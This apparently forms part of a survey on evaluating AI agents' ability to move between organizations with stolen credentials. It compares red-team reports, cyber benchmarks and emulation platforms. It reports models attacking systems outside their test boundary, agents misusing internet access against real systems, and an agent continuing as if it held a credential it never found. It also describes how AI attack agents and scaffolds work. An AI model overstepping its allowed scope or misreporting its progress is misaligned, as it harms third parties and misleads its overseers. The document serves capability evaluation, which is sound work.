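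CISA told the organization about the web shell immediately, because a real attacker could have used it too. That prompted the defenders to start hunting, and they removed much of the red team's access, leaving it with a foothold on only four machines. The team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders would only watch. The final result therefore covers both a period of active defense and a period of observation. Throughout, the defenders largely missed what the team did on Windows systems.

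The second phase of both assessments is the nearest thing in these reports to a standard test. Each time, the red team carried out 13 "measurable events" from almost the same list, including a scan of the internal network, the removal of a gigabyte of mock data and a simulated ransomware attack. In the 2022 assessment, the organization reported no reaction to 10 of the 13. In the other three cases, it isolated a computer, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four users reported the fake ransomware. (CISA's summary is harsher and describes the organization as detecting nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response.)

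The second organization reported some reaction to most of the events, although several reactions were automatic. Neither organization reported reacting to the events that tested lateral movement.

The second organization may well have had better defenses, but a score based on these results would not establish that. CISA warns that in the second assessment its team could not fully see the organization's responses and had no neutral team to help judge them. More importantly, the events, like the tests in Atomic Red Team, measure the defender's performance rather than the attacker's.

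### Suppliers and pooled tests in European finance

The Salesloft intruder reached hundreds of companies through a shared supplier, and tests under DORA can include suppliers. A financial firm must identify the outside technology services that support its critical or important functions. If it includes a supplier in the test, it must ensure the supplier takes part. Contracts for these services must oblige the supplier to cooperate.

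A cloud company that serves ten banks could face ten separate tests, any of which might disrupt customers outside finance. DORA allows a pooled test, which counts for every financial firm taking part, when a supplier's participation could reasonably be expected to harm its service to customers outside the law's scope, or the confidentiality of their data. A financial firm and the supplier may then agree in writing that the supplier will hire an external tester. One designated financial firm directs the test, and each firm still carries out its own risk assessment.

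The European Commission requires at least one scenario in a pooled test to include the supplier's systems that support the firms' important functions. This is fairly close to requiring a test of movement between organizations, but testers can meet the requirement without attempting such movement. They could break into the supplier and use what they found there to enter a bank, as in the Salesloft case. They could also attack the supplier in one scenario and the banks in the others, without using access to one organization to get into another.

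The rules also provide for joint tests of several firms in the same group that share systems or use the same technology provider within the group. These tests might be easier to arrange, but the firms are less likely to count as separate organizations.

Very little of what these tests find reaches the public. The firm gives its regulator a plan for repairs and a summary, which includes the flags that the testers captured, the flags they missed and the leg-ups they used. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) also lists these items. TIBER-EU is the bank's framework for such tests, and the EU rules draw on it. Regulators may therefore already hold much of the information needed to work out how often skilled people succeed at various kinds of attack. In return, the regulator gives the firm an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation must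 state the dates and the functions in scope, among other things, but need not report outcomes. Results for individual firms do not appear to be public, understandably, since a full report would be very useful to a real intruder.

Britain publishes a little more. Its financial regulators run a similar program called CBEST, and the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* presents lessons from recent tests across the sector. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* highlights weak identity controls and slow repair of known software flaws. Such weaknesses help an intruder use stolen credentials, but general themes don't show how many teams tried to enter through a supplier or how many succeeded.

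### Why the reports tell a story

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) says that a test should show the firm its strengths and weaknesses and "will not result in a 'pass or fail'". The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) therefore asks testers for a storyline, findings, probable causes and recommended fixes. CISA's advisories have much the same structure.

This kind of report suits the organization that has to make the repairs. A bank gains much more from learning that its testers got in through a former employee's account that nobody had closed than from learning that they scored 67%.

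A score would also be hard to interpret because it depends on both the attacker and the defender. A red team that captures two of three flags at a well-defended firm might be better than one that captures all three at a careless firm. A missed flag could reflect strong defenses, a short schedule or a poor choice of route, and the reader needs the team's account of what happened to tell which.

### How far this can serve as a human baseline

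The clearest finding from red-team reports is that the task is possible. SILENTSHIELD shows that skilled people can start in one organization, work through a second and enter a third, on live networks where no one had planted a path for them to find. The team had to notice that the connections existed and work out which credentials might be useful where.

In the second critical infrastructure assessment, the team reached several Linux servers within a week and a domain controller in about two weeks. CISA says that gaining access to Active Directory is "not unusual" in most of its engagements. This is roughly the closest these advisories come to reporting a success rate, and it concerns movement within a single organization.

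There is one published case of a red team successfully moving between organizations. CISA does not report how many other SILENTSHIELD teams looked for a route to a partner and failed, so the success rate is unknown. CISA also prepares these advisories with the assessed organization to teach lessons to defenders, so the published cases are probably not typical of what red teams achieve.

The advisories also omit the number of people on an assessment and the hours they worked, giving only its length in months. An AI agent can work all night and run in many copies, so comparing it with a human team by calendar time would be close to meaningless. The EU rules give evaluators some idea of the human experience they would be comparing an agent with, because they normally require an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years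 each.

Professional red teams work under restrictions that a criminal would ignore. They have a deadline, must avoid damage, and sometimes have to disclose how they got in. They also get help, and defenders occasionally agree to stand down. The restrictions make red teams look weaker than real intruders and the help makes them look stronger, but readers can't reliably tell from a published account which effect is larger. An AI agent in a simulated network has its own advantages, such as a planted attack path and often no active defenders. If an agent finished faster than a red team under those conditions, it would be hard to say what the result showed about the agent's ability.

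More reporting would fill some of these gaps, but it would not supply repeated trials, because an assessment is meant to change the network. After SILENTSHIELD, the agency removed more than 30% of its service accounts, began changing the passwords on the rest, and rebuilt whole clusters of servers from scratch. A second red team, human or AI, would have faced a different and presumably harder target. A fair comparison needs people and agents to attack the same network from the same starting point, several times each, and no organization will leave its weaknesses in place for that. Evaluators can reset a simulated network between trials, but they then have to show that it resembles real ones.

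## Knowledge tests and capture-the-flag tasks as substitutes

Knowledge tests and capture-the-flag tasks are attractive substitutes for real intrusions because they are repeatable. An evaluator can give the same question or puzzle to twenty models, five times each, while a human red team gets one good try at a network before the owner repairs it. But designers get this repeatability by leaving out much of what an intruder has to cope with, including some of the hardest parts of moving between organizations.

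### Exams

Knowledge tests are mostly multiple-choice exams. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, a collection of tests that the company Alias Robotics published in October 2025, includes three of them. The largest, CyberMetric, has about 10,000 questions on subjects such as network security. (MITRE's OCCULT framework for evaluating AI attackers includes question sets too.)

Scores on CyberMetric, a knowledge test, barely distinguish one model from another. Five models all scored between 87% and 89% on its first 4,500 questions. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, scored 88%, slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 at 87%, but it solved only 10% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 28%.

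A low score isn't much more informative than a high one. The lowest score on any of the exams was GPT-5's 61% on questions about interpreting threat reports, yet GPT-5 also had the best score on CAIBench's cyber ranges.

### What the designer of a puzzle provides

Capture-the-flag tasks, unlike knowledge tests, require the agent to act, but the designer tells it what to look for and guarantees that a solution exists. The target is a small set of files or machines. The agent learns at once whether its answer is right, and it is not penalized for activity that would set off alarms on a monitored network.

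The most important limitation of these puzzles for measuring whether an agent can carry credentials into another organization is their small target. A password found in a puzzle probably works somewhere else in the same puzzle, so the agent can try it on everything within reach. The Salesloft intruder had to work out what each stolen credential gave access to. Some of CAIBench's exercises involve reusing a credential or moving laterally, but the system that accepts the credential is always inside the exercise.

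In a capture-the-flag task, an agent that looked for weaknesses outside the target would be breaking the rules. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard task will go after systems outside it. With its production safeguards off, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This test is useful, but it measures whether an agent will stay inside the target, not how far it could get outside. The boundary can also fail. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges that it gave agents internet access for a cyber test and that, in a small number of runs, they used it against real systems.

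Capture-the-flag tasks are also guaranteed to have a solution, which matters nearly as much. An agent that knows a solution exists has good reason to keep trying, whereas an intruder with a stolen access token doesn't know whether it will work anywhere. Okta, for example, rejected one such attempt. Part of the skill is deciding when to give up on a credential and try something else, and a task with a guaranteed solution hardly tests that.

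Noise matters because the second organization's logs can record failed attempts, as Cloudflare's did. CAIBench lists brute-force password guessing as a required technique in three of the ten exercises it calls ranges. Guessing is a sensible way to solve an exercise, but at a bank the failed guesses might well get the intrusion detected and stopped.

The known goal and instant confirmation in capture-the-flag tasks seem less important here. Many real intruders know what they want, such as customer records, and a login attempt usually shows quickly whether a credential works. After logging in, the intruder has a harder time confirming whose system it is and whether the account can reach anything useful.

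### Results from 2025 and 2026

Cybench was for a while the standard set of puzzles, and CAIBench describes it as widely adopted by AI companies. In CAIBench's October 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on it, 46%. That score is now largely outdated. Claude Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, and *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for the model, reports that it saturates nearly all existing cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench is very likely one of them.

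A live contest avoids one problem with a fixed set of puzzles, because nobody has published the answers yet. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5 in three contests with new challenges. In the hardest, it finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, between two of the world's top-ranked teams. It finished 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two. The researchers pasted each challenge into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and when ChatGPT got an answer wrong, they pasted in the error message.

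These placings are impressive, but they are based on only ten solved challenges across the three contests. In one challenge, GPT-5 recovered the secret key from a flawed message-signing scheme in 35 minutes, while the median time for human teams was almost six hours. Human times were counted from the challenge's release, so they include any time a team spent on other puzzles. The fastest human team took 25 minutes.

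Reworr and colleagues describe three challenges in detail, two about cryptography and one about controlling a simulated power supply. None involves moving between machines. The researchers wrote in November 2025 that AI systems still needed human guidance to link individual exploits into a full campaign. That is out of date, because in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) two models take over a whole simulated network without human help. Nobody could have predicted this from the contest placings alone.

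AISI has its own suite of narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. They cover skills such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its finished form. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts the number of tasks at 95 and gives these average pass rates for the expert tier:

- GPT-5.5: 71.4%
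- Claude Mythos Preview: 68.6%
- GPT-5.4: 52.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 48.6%

The order of the top two models means very little. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts, for example five at each of 21 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 was ahead by three attempts. The AI Security Institute had also reported a higher figure for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 73%, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million text tokens. It is unclear why the two Mythos Preview figures differ, but they differ by more than the two models do. The evidence for improvement over time is much stronger, since no model could complete an expert task before April 2025.

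By July the suite had 96 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on the 70 that AISI uses for comparisons with older models. Only eight of the 70 are expert tasks, which would typically require ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

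The most recent of these single-skill results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests in September 2026. The paper includes 22 "atomic" challenges in three areas. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both network attack simulation and finding and exploiting software flaws, but only 52% in evasion.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score in network attack simulation is limited evidence that it can move between organizations. The tasks are narrow and well-defined, and Irregular doesn't report that any of the simulated networks included a second organization with its own administrators and defenders. The evasion score may be more useful. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 challenges, and both must have been evasion challenges, since it had perfect averages in the other two areas. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion, so the newer model was hardly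 better at it. An agent that is weak at evasion could still get into a second organization, especially one that doesn't read its alerts, but it would have more trouble staying there.

### Do puzzle scores predict longer attacks?

CAIBench is useful here because it reports results for some of the same models on exams, puzzles and longer exercises. Base is its set of easier puzzles. The models alias0 and alias1 are Alias Robotics' own.

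| Model | CyberMetric exam | Base puzzles | Cybench puzzles | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 75% | 46% | 50% |
| alias1 | 89% | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| alias0 | 88% | 67% | 14% | 30% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18 points higher than GPT-5 on Cybench but slightly lower on the ranges. The puzzles were still of some use as a guide, since alias0 had the lowest score on both Cybench and the ranges. But alias0 did as well as alias1 on the easier puzzles and fell behind only on the harder ones.

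Four models can't support a much stronger conclusion. With only ten ranges, GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably reflects a single exercise. The researchers also used different agents, one with a single tool for the puzzles and a "red team agent" for the ranges, apparently with twice as many steps allowed. The comparison also calls for some caution because Alias Robotics was testing its own models against competitors' models.

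All four models scored higher on the ranges than on Cybench, so the longer exercises seem to have been easier than the puzzles. The paper makes a good case that knowing about attacks is different from carrying them out, but it doesn't settle whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones, because length and difficulty don't increase together in its tests.

CAIBench also runs 20-minute contests in which two agents each attack the other's machine and defend their own. In one set, alias1 ran in Alias Robotics' own agent software and competed against four other companies' agents on two of the easiest machines. It scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5, which powered one of the losing agents, had beaten it on both puzzle sets. The software around a model can apparently matter as much as the model, at least in short contests, so a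 puzzle score from one setup may not reliably predict how the same model performs in another.

AISI's results for downloadable models are better evidence because a single evaluator ran both kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but on the 32-step corporate network attack it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the network attack. Both models looked like stronger attackers on the narrow tasks than on the network. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few cyber ranges.

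Irregular's tests show the same pattern. On single skills, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% in network attack simulation and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, not far behind GPT-6 Astra. But on a separate set of ten multi-stage scenarios, Sol's average success rate was 27%, compared with 59% for Astra. Two agents with almost equal scores on single skills might perform very differently on whole attacks, because small differences near the top of a scale can add up over many steps. An agent that completed each step of a twenty-step attack 94% of the time would complete the whole attack only about 29% of the time, while one that never failed a step would always finish. Real attacks are more forgiving, because an agent can often retry a step or go around it.

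### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to separate them. AISI's narrow tasks reached that point in the spring of 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but AISI could no longer estimate it precisely for the newest models. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

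AISI got these results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time, and because success rates without the limit are too high for the calculation to work. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The low limit makes sense for tracking progress, but it makes the results a weaker guide to what an attacker could do with the same model, since an attacker can buy more tokens.

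GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks and almost none of its attempts at the longest ones. The time a task takes a person therefore isn't a very good guide to whether a model can do it, and a model that can do 12-hour tasks can't necessarily do everything an expert does in 12 hours. An agent might fail to recognize a credential for another company's system, even if a person could do so in two minutes.

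Contamination is a different problem, which arises when a model has seen a test's answers, or something close to them, during training. The clearest recent example involves *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark built from 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *ExploitBench* gives the agent a description of each bug and the patch that fixed it, then grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The agent gets 300 turns, may submit work for grading as often as it likes, and keeps credit for any capability it has demonstrated once.

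In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top capability on 18 of the 41 bugs. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 reached it. It did so on one bug, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line software. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it was concerned about contamination in that result, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. On the newer bugs, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

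Memorized answers may not explain all of GPT-6 Astra's 61-point drop, because the second test is also harder in other ways. OpenAI notes that some of the newer bugs may not allow an attacker to run code, in which case no model could score 100%. The attacks must also work on official releases of Chrome as well as on V8, and only complete success counts, whereas the original benchmark gives partial credit. OpenAI also attributes Sol's 5.5% score to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% when the model ran into fewer limits.

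So 61 points is better read as a rough upper limit on the effect of contamination than as an estimate of it. The 39% is arguably more informative. It corresponds to about eight of the 20 bugs, all of them recent, and in the process GPT-6 Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before.

Contamination probably inflates some of the skills needed to move between organizations more than others. Thousands of companies run the same browser, so a memorized bug in it is useful in many places. A particular company's passwords and supplier arrangements are much less likely to be in the training data, so an agent would have to discover them during the attack. But hobbyists publish walkthroughs of practice networks, and all ten of CAIBench's ranges come from public collections, so a model may have already read where the password is and what it opens.

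### Using narrow tasks to find a missing skill

The strongest argument for narrow tasks is that they can show what an agent lacks. If getting into a second organization requires some skill and an agent reliably fails at it, the agent can't get in by that route, however good its other skills are. Narrow tasks suit this purpose because they cost less, so evaluators can run many of them, though the saving is smaller than one might expect. A run on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, against roughly $15 for a narrow task that the model always solved.

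Failures on capture-the-flag tasks are also easier to interpret. AISI points out that when a model stalls partway through a range, it is unclear from the record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Testing that step alone would help to separate the two. ExploitBench does something like this for browser attacks. Lee and Brumley found that the publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often crash the program, but almost never get out of the sandbox, the barrier that confines damage to one part of the browser's memory. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown where they stopped. The benchmark also fixes the version of all the software involved, so the same bug should behave the same way years later.

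A model may fail a task because of the test's limits. GPT-5.5 failed one of AISI's six longest tasks under a token limit, then solved it on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. An evaluator who stopped at the first result would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the skill.

The skill being tested also has to be necessary for the attack, and it is easy to be wrong about that. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives an example. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 bugs. It still finished the 32-step corporate network attack in one of ten attempts, so that attack evidently didn't require the ability to write browser exploits.

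Moving between organizations may not require developing exploits. The Salesloft intruder and the SILENTSHIELD team both did it with credentials, so failure on ExploitBench would be poor evidence that an agent couldn't do the same. Failure to recognize that a credential found in one organization works in another would be more relevant, but none of these suites scores that separately.

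## Experiments that run AI agents on emulation platforms

Unlike narrow tasks, emulation platforms let an agent attempt a whole chain of steps across several machines. For example, an evaluator can check whether the agent finds a password on one machine and uses it on another.

These experiments test more than the model. Every agent also needs a scaffold, the software that turns the model's decisions into commands, returns the results and records progress. Someone may also have given the agent a plan. A good score might therefore come from a capable model, a capable scaffold or a good plan, and published experiments differ greatly in which of these they measure.

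### Scripts for Caldera

The simplest way to combine a language model with Caldera is to have the model write an attack plan for Caldera to carry out. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that does this using reports about real attackers. One early failure can invalidate every later stage, so the system sorts each error into a known type and prompts the model for a repair.

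This could save a security team a lot of work. But success means that the system reproduced an attack described in a report, in which the real attackers had already found the way in.

*ARENA* (2026), a paper on AI defenders, points to a related limit of Caldera and similar platforms, which rely on a human operator to fill in the details of the target, including the credentials.

A fixed attack script is more useful when the AI is the defender. In *COHORT* (2026), a model suggests changes to a network's defenses, and Caldera replays the same four attacks against them. The replay is deterministic for a given scenario and network state, so variation between repeated trials comes from the model. The design is clean, but it doesn't test the model as an attacker.

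### OCCULT

MITRE started a project called OCCULT in spring 2024 to measure what language models could do in an attack. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues presented the framework in *OCCULT* (February 2025). They wanted scores that were more informative than the all-or-nothing results of capture-the-flag tasks and that related to threats defenders would recognize.

According to Cyber Security News, OCCULT classifies tests along three dimensions:

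- The capability area is the part of an attack that the test covers.
- The use case is the role the model plays for the attacker. As SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* explains, this can range from giving advice to running the operation automatically.
- The reasoning power is the kind of thinking that the test demands.

How the model would be used seems especially important here. A model that can explain to a criminal what a stolen access token can be used for poses a different threat from one that can find and use the token unaided, and a single score for "credential skills" would not distinguish the two.

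Kouremetis and colleagues built three example benchmarks. One, the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL), is a multiple-choice exam on attackers' techniques. Its 30-question version covers 44 ATT&CK techniques and varies details such as usernames so that a model can't rely on memorized answers. Cyber Security News reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on this version and Mixtral 8x22B, an older model, scored 60%. On a longer version with 183 questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8%, according to GBHackers (2025). It was the first model that MITRE found to pass 90%. The models were weaker on two techniques for obtaining credentials, averaging less than 50%.

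Another benchmark gives a model artificial Active Directory data and checks whether it can find the same attack routes as a standard mapping program. Mixtral 8x22B got 60% of the simple tasks right, and performance fell on complex ones. This benchmark comes closer to testing whether a model can work out what a credential gives access to, but it supplies data that an intruder would have to collect.

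Only the remaining benchmark requires the model to act. It makes the model the attacker in CyberLayer, MITRE's network simulation. The Llama and Mixtral families did much better on it than earlier models.

These results are out of date because all of the models are far behind current ones. MITRE does not appear to have published a second set. In August 2025, two members of the team, Marissa Dotter and Gianpaolo Russo, described their plans to Infosecurity Magazine. They were pairing models with Caldera and simulated networks, and recording the models' reasoning and tool use along with activity on the network. They wanted to measure how well an agent adapts and how visible it is to defenders. They also hoped to release papers and tools, and were considering a shared center for evaluating cyber agents.

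The exam and the mapping test mostly measure the model, because it has little scaffolding, while CyberLayer results also depend on the interface. MITRE's summary of the benchmarks describes no boundary between organizations in any of them.

### MHBench and the Incalmo layer

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of how much a scaffold can matter. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten of the networks by hand and generated the other 30 with an algorithm. In some networks the attacker has to copy key data, and in the rest it has to take control of key machines. An earlier version of MHBench had ten networks, and the survey *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026) still describes that version.

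One of the networks imitates the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit reporting company. In that breach, the intruders broke into web servers, found credentials on one of them and used those to move laterally to databases within the same company.

Singer and colleagues first let models issue commands directly. The best setup, Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt written with an expert's help, reached a key asset in only 3 of the 40 networks. In a closer analysis of this setup with several models, 47% to 90% of what the agents tried was irrelevant to the goal. The agents also got many of the relevant tasks wrong, and a mistake at one machine kept them from discovering anything beyond it.

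The researchers then put a layer called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model chose among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carried them out. Other parts of Incalmo recorded what the agent had found, suggested routes and maintained control of captured machines. With Incalmo, the same model succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks.

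Since the model was the same in both cases, the improvement came from the scaffold. Further tests on ten of the networks support this:

- With Incalmo, each of ten different models succeeded in six to nine of the networks. Some were small, cheap models.
- Without the five broad tasks, none of the ten models succeeded in any network, although they could still choose from 19 smaller predefined actions. Singer and colleagues consider this setup similar to one of OCCULT's own case studies.
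- With the broad tasks but without direct access to the records and suggested routes, models succeeded in one to five fewer networks.

They also had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out all five broad tasks itself in three networks, and it failed in each network. It could succeed when it did only one task, such as lateral movement, and the conventional programs did the rest.

So 37 out of 40 is a result for a model and Incalmo together, and Incalmo handled much of the task. Its programs search each captured machine for credentials, and it suggests which machines might be reachable next. The model still has to decide what to do with that information, but that is much easier than noticing an unlabeled password among thousands of files and working out whose system it opens.

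The result is still relevant to risk, because Incalmo is public and an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system made the attack work. Testing the combined system is a reasonable way to estimate what somebody could do with a given model. The result is misleading only if a reader takes it as a measurement of the model alone.

The definition of success is also generous. An agent succeeds in a network if it gets one key asset in at least one of five trials. By stricter standards, the results are still good but less striking. Incalmo with Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five trials in 28 networks. Across all its trials combined, it captured every key asset in nine networks. In some trials, the model took one asset and then stopped.

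The three networks where the system failed each required it to scan from outside the network and again from inside, and it didn't seem to account for the scans giving different results. An agent moving between organizations would face the same problem, because a supplier's systems may be visible only from inside a customer's network, or the other way round.

None of the 40 networks had active defenders, and the benchmark models enterprises one at a time. There was no second organization to enter.

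Newer models probably need Incalmo less. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a different scaffold and given an hour per network, captured 67 of 164 flags across eight MHBench networks, including every flag in four of the smaller ones. The scoring and choice of networks differ from Singer and colleagues', so the results can't be compared directly, but Opus 4.6 clearly did better than the earlier models did without help.

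The same researchers added AI defenders to two of the networks. When the defenders controlled every machine, the attacker captured no flags, down from all 6 in one network and 20 of 30 in the other. But in the larger network, the defenders did this by making every server unreachable, which would also stop most of a real company's business.

### One company and three degrees of guidance

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) argue that a layer like Incalmo hides the errors that most often stop an agent in practice. In their study, which Canada's National Research Council conducted for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, agents therefore had to issue their own commands and recover from their own mistakes.

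The test environment is one simulated company with a single Windows domain. The agent starts with a foothold on one machine and has to read a protected file on another. The easier scenario has nine steps, in which the agent establishes itself, obtains a privileged credential, takes on a new identity, reaches the target, reads the file and cleans up. The harder scenario has ten steps and more stages of movement. The agent must recover a password, reuse it to gain more control of an intermediate machine, and from there reach the server that manages the domain.

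Each model worked under three degrees of guidance:

- With an expert plan, it received a fixed list of tasks and the evidence that would count as completing each one.
- With its own plan, it received the goal and some background facts, then divided the work into tasks itself.
- With the goal only, it also had to explore the network and build its own map of machines, accounts and permissions.

Even the last mode gave the agent some help. The prompt for building the map told the model to record credentials, trust relationships and possible lateral movement, so the agent didn't have to work out that these mattered.

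The table gives the number of tasks completed out of the total in the plan. Mamun and colleagues tested five models in the nine-step scenario and report results for four in the ten-step one.

| Model | Nine steps: expert plan | Nine steps: own plan | Nine steps: goal only | Ten steps: expert plan | Ten steps: own plan | Ten steps: goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
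| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1/9 | 2/10 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Three models given an expert plan completed the whole nine-step chain, including the change of identity, in 17 to 33 minutes. This is impressive because they worked without a layer like Incalmo.

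The result is weaker evidence of whether the agents could have found the route themselves, because they were following an expert plan that listed what to do and in what order. One step is labeled "discovery", but an agent completes it by getting a control program running on the machine, which requires no discovery. Three of the nine steps are preparation and cleanup. Mamun and colleagues compare the agents to junior operators following explicit instructions, which seems about right.

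Results were much worse in the ten-step scenario. Even with the expert plan, the best models completed only six steps, and the protected file comes at step eight. Without an expert plan, most models completed a smaller share of their tasks in both scenarios.

Credentials caused many of the problems. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens looking for a credential without finding it. The model then continued as if it had found the credential and tried an old administrator password on a new machine, where the password didn't work.

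The service hosting DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly returned rate-limit errors during the model's attempts. Its score of 1 out of 9 may partly reflect those errors rather than the model's ability.

### What the percentages hide

Mamun and colleagues convert the task counts into percentages, which are hard to compare when the agents wrote their own plans. In the nine-step scenario, Gemini 3 Pro completed 5 of the 9 tasks in its plan (56%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10 of the 20 in its plan (50%). Gemini ranks higher, but the two agents divided the work differently, so these figures don't show which got further.

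An agent could even raise its score by describing the same work differently. Suppose it completes five tasks and fails at four, for a score of 56%. If it had split each completed task into two smaller ones, it would have completed 10 of 14, or 71%, without doing anything more on the network. Nothing suggests that the models did this deliberately, but the percentages would be unreliable either way.

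The table also shows only the best of several runs for each entry, and Mamun and colleagues call these figures an upper bound. When agents used their own plans, results ranged from 0 to 19 of 20 tasks, and the results tables omit the run that scored zero. Best runs are useful for testing whether a model can ever do something, but they are a poor guide to how often it will.

Mamun and colleagues record Claude Opus 4.5's score of 19 out of 20 as 100%. The model failed one task, finding the administrator's credentials, but reached the protected file by another route. They gave it full marks because it had achieved the objective, and flagged the case as atypical.

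Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, completed 16 of 20 tasks, recorded as a score of 80%. It never reached the protected file, which was the goal of the other tasks.

Evaluators who want to know whether an agent can achieve a goal should score each run by whether the agent achieved it. By that measure, the first run succeeded and the second failed. The first agent arguably deserves extra credit for finding a way around an obstacle, as a good intruder would. An evaluator who required the planned chain would have penalized it.

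But reaching the goal isn't enough to show that an agent can move between organizations with credentials either. The Opus run would be weak evidence of this even if the file had belonged to another company, because the agent failed to obtain the credential that the test was supposed to be about. An evaluator would need to establish what the agent used to get in and where that came from, which can't be determined from the percentage of tasks completed or a yes-or-no result.

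### Language models as judges

Reading the logs by hand to decide whether each task is complete is slow. Mamun and colleagues instead used a language model, which compares the output from the network with the success criteria and classifies them as met or unmet.

In each run, the same model served as both agent and judge. The researchers chose this so that mixing models wouldn't confuse the results. But a model that tends to mistake weak evidence for success may then make that mistake both as agent and as judge. When the agent works from its own plan, the same model writes the plan, carries it out and judges the result.

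The researchers compared every verdict in the expert-plan runs with the logs and found that the judge had applied the criteria as intended. But those runs had the clearest criteria, and the researchers did not report a similar audit of the others. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the judge was prone to both rejecting real successes and accepting insufficient evidence. They released the complete logs, so other researchers can check the verdicts.

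The judge did catch some important failures. It did not credit the Opus run with finding the administrator's credentials, and it marked Sonnet's fruitless search as unmet. Checking for something concrete, such as whether a new session is running under the right account, seems much safer than asking a model whether the output looks successful.

### Imitating named attacker groups

A red team that wants to know how its network would fare against a particular hacking group needs an agent that attacks as that group would. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this in *Synthetic APTs*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ATT&CK profiles of five groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) and ran each version against each of two AI defenders on each of two simulated networks, for a total of 20 runs.

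On the network that models a single company, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. This measure, precision, differs from coverage, which is the share of the group's known techniques that the agent used. An agent that only scanned the network and guessed passwords could have perfect precision for any group known to do both, while imitating almost nothing distinctive about it.

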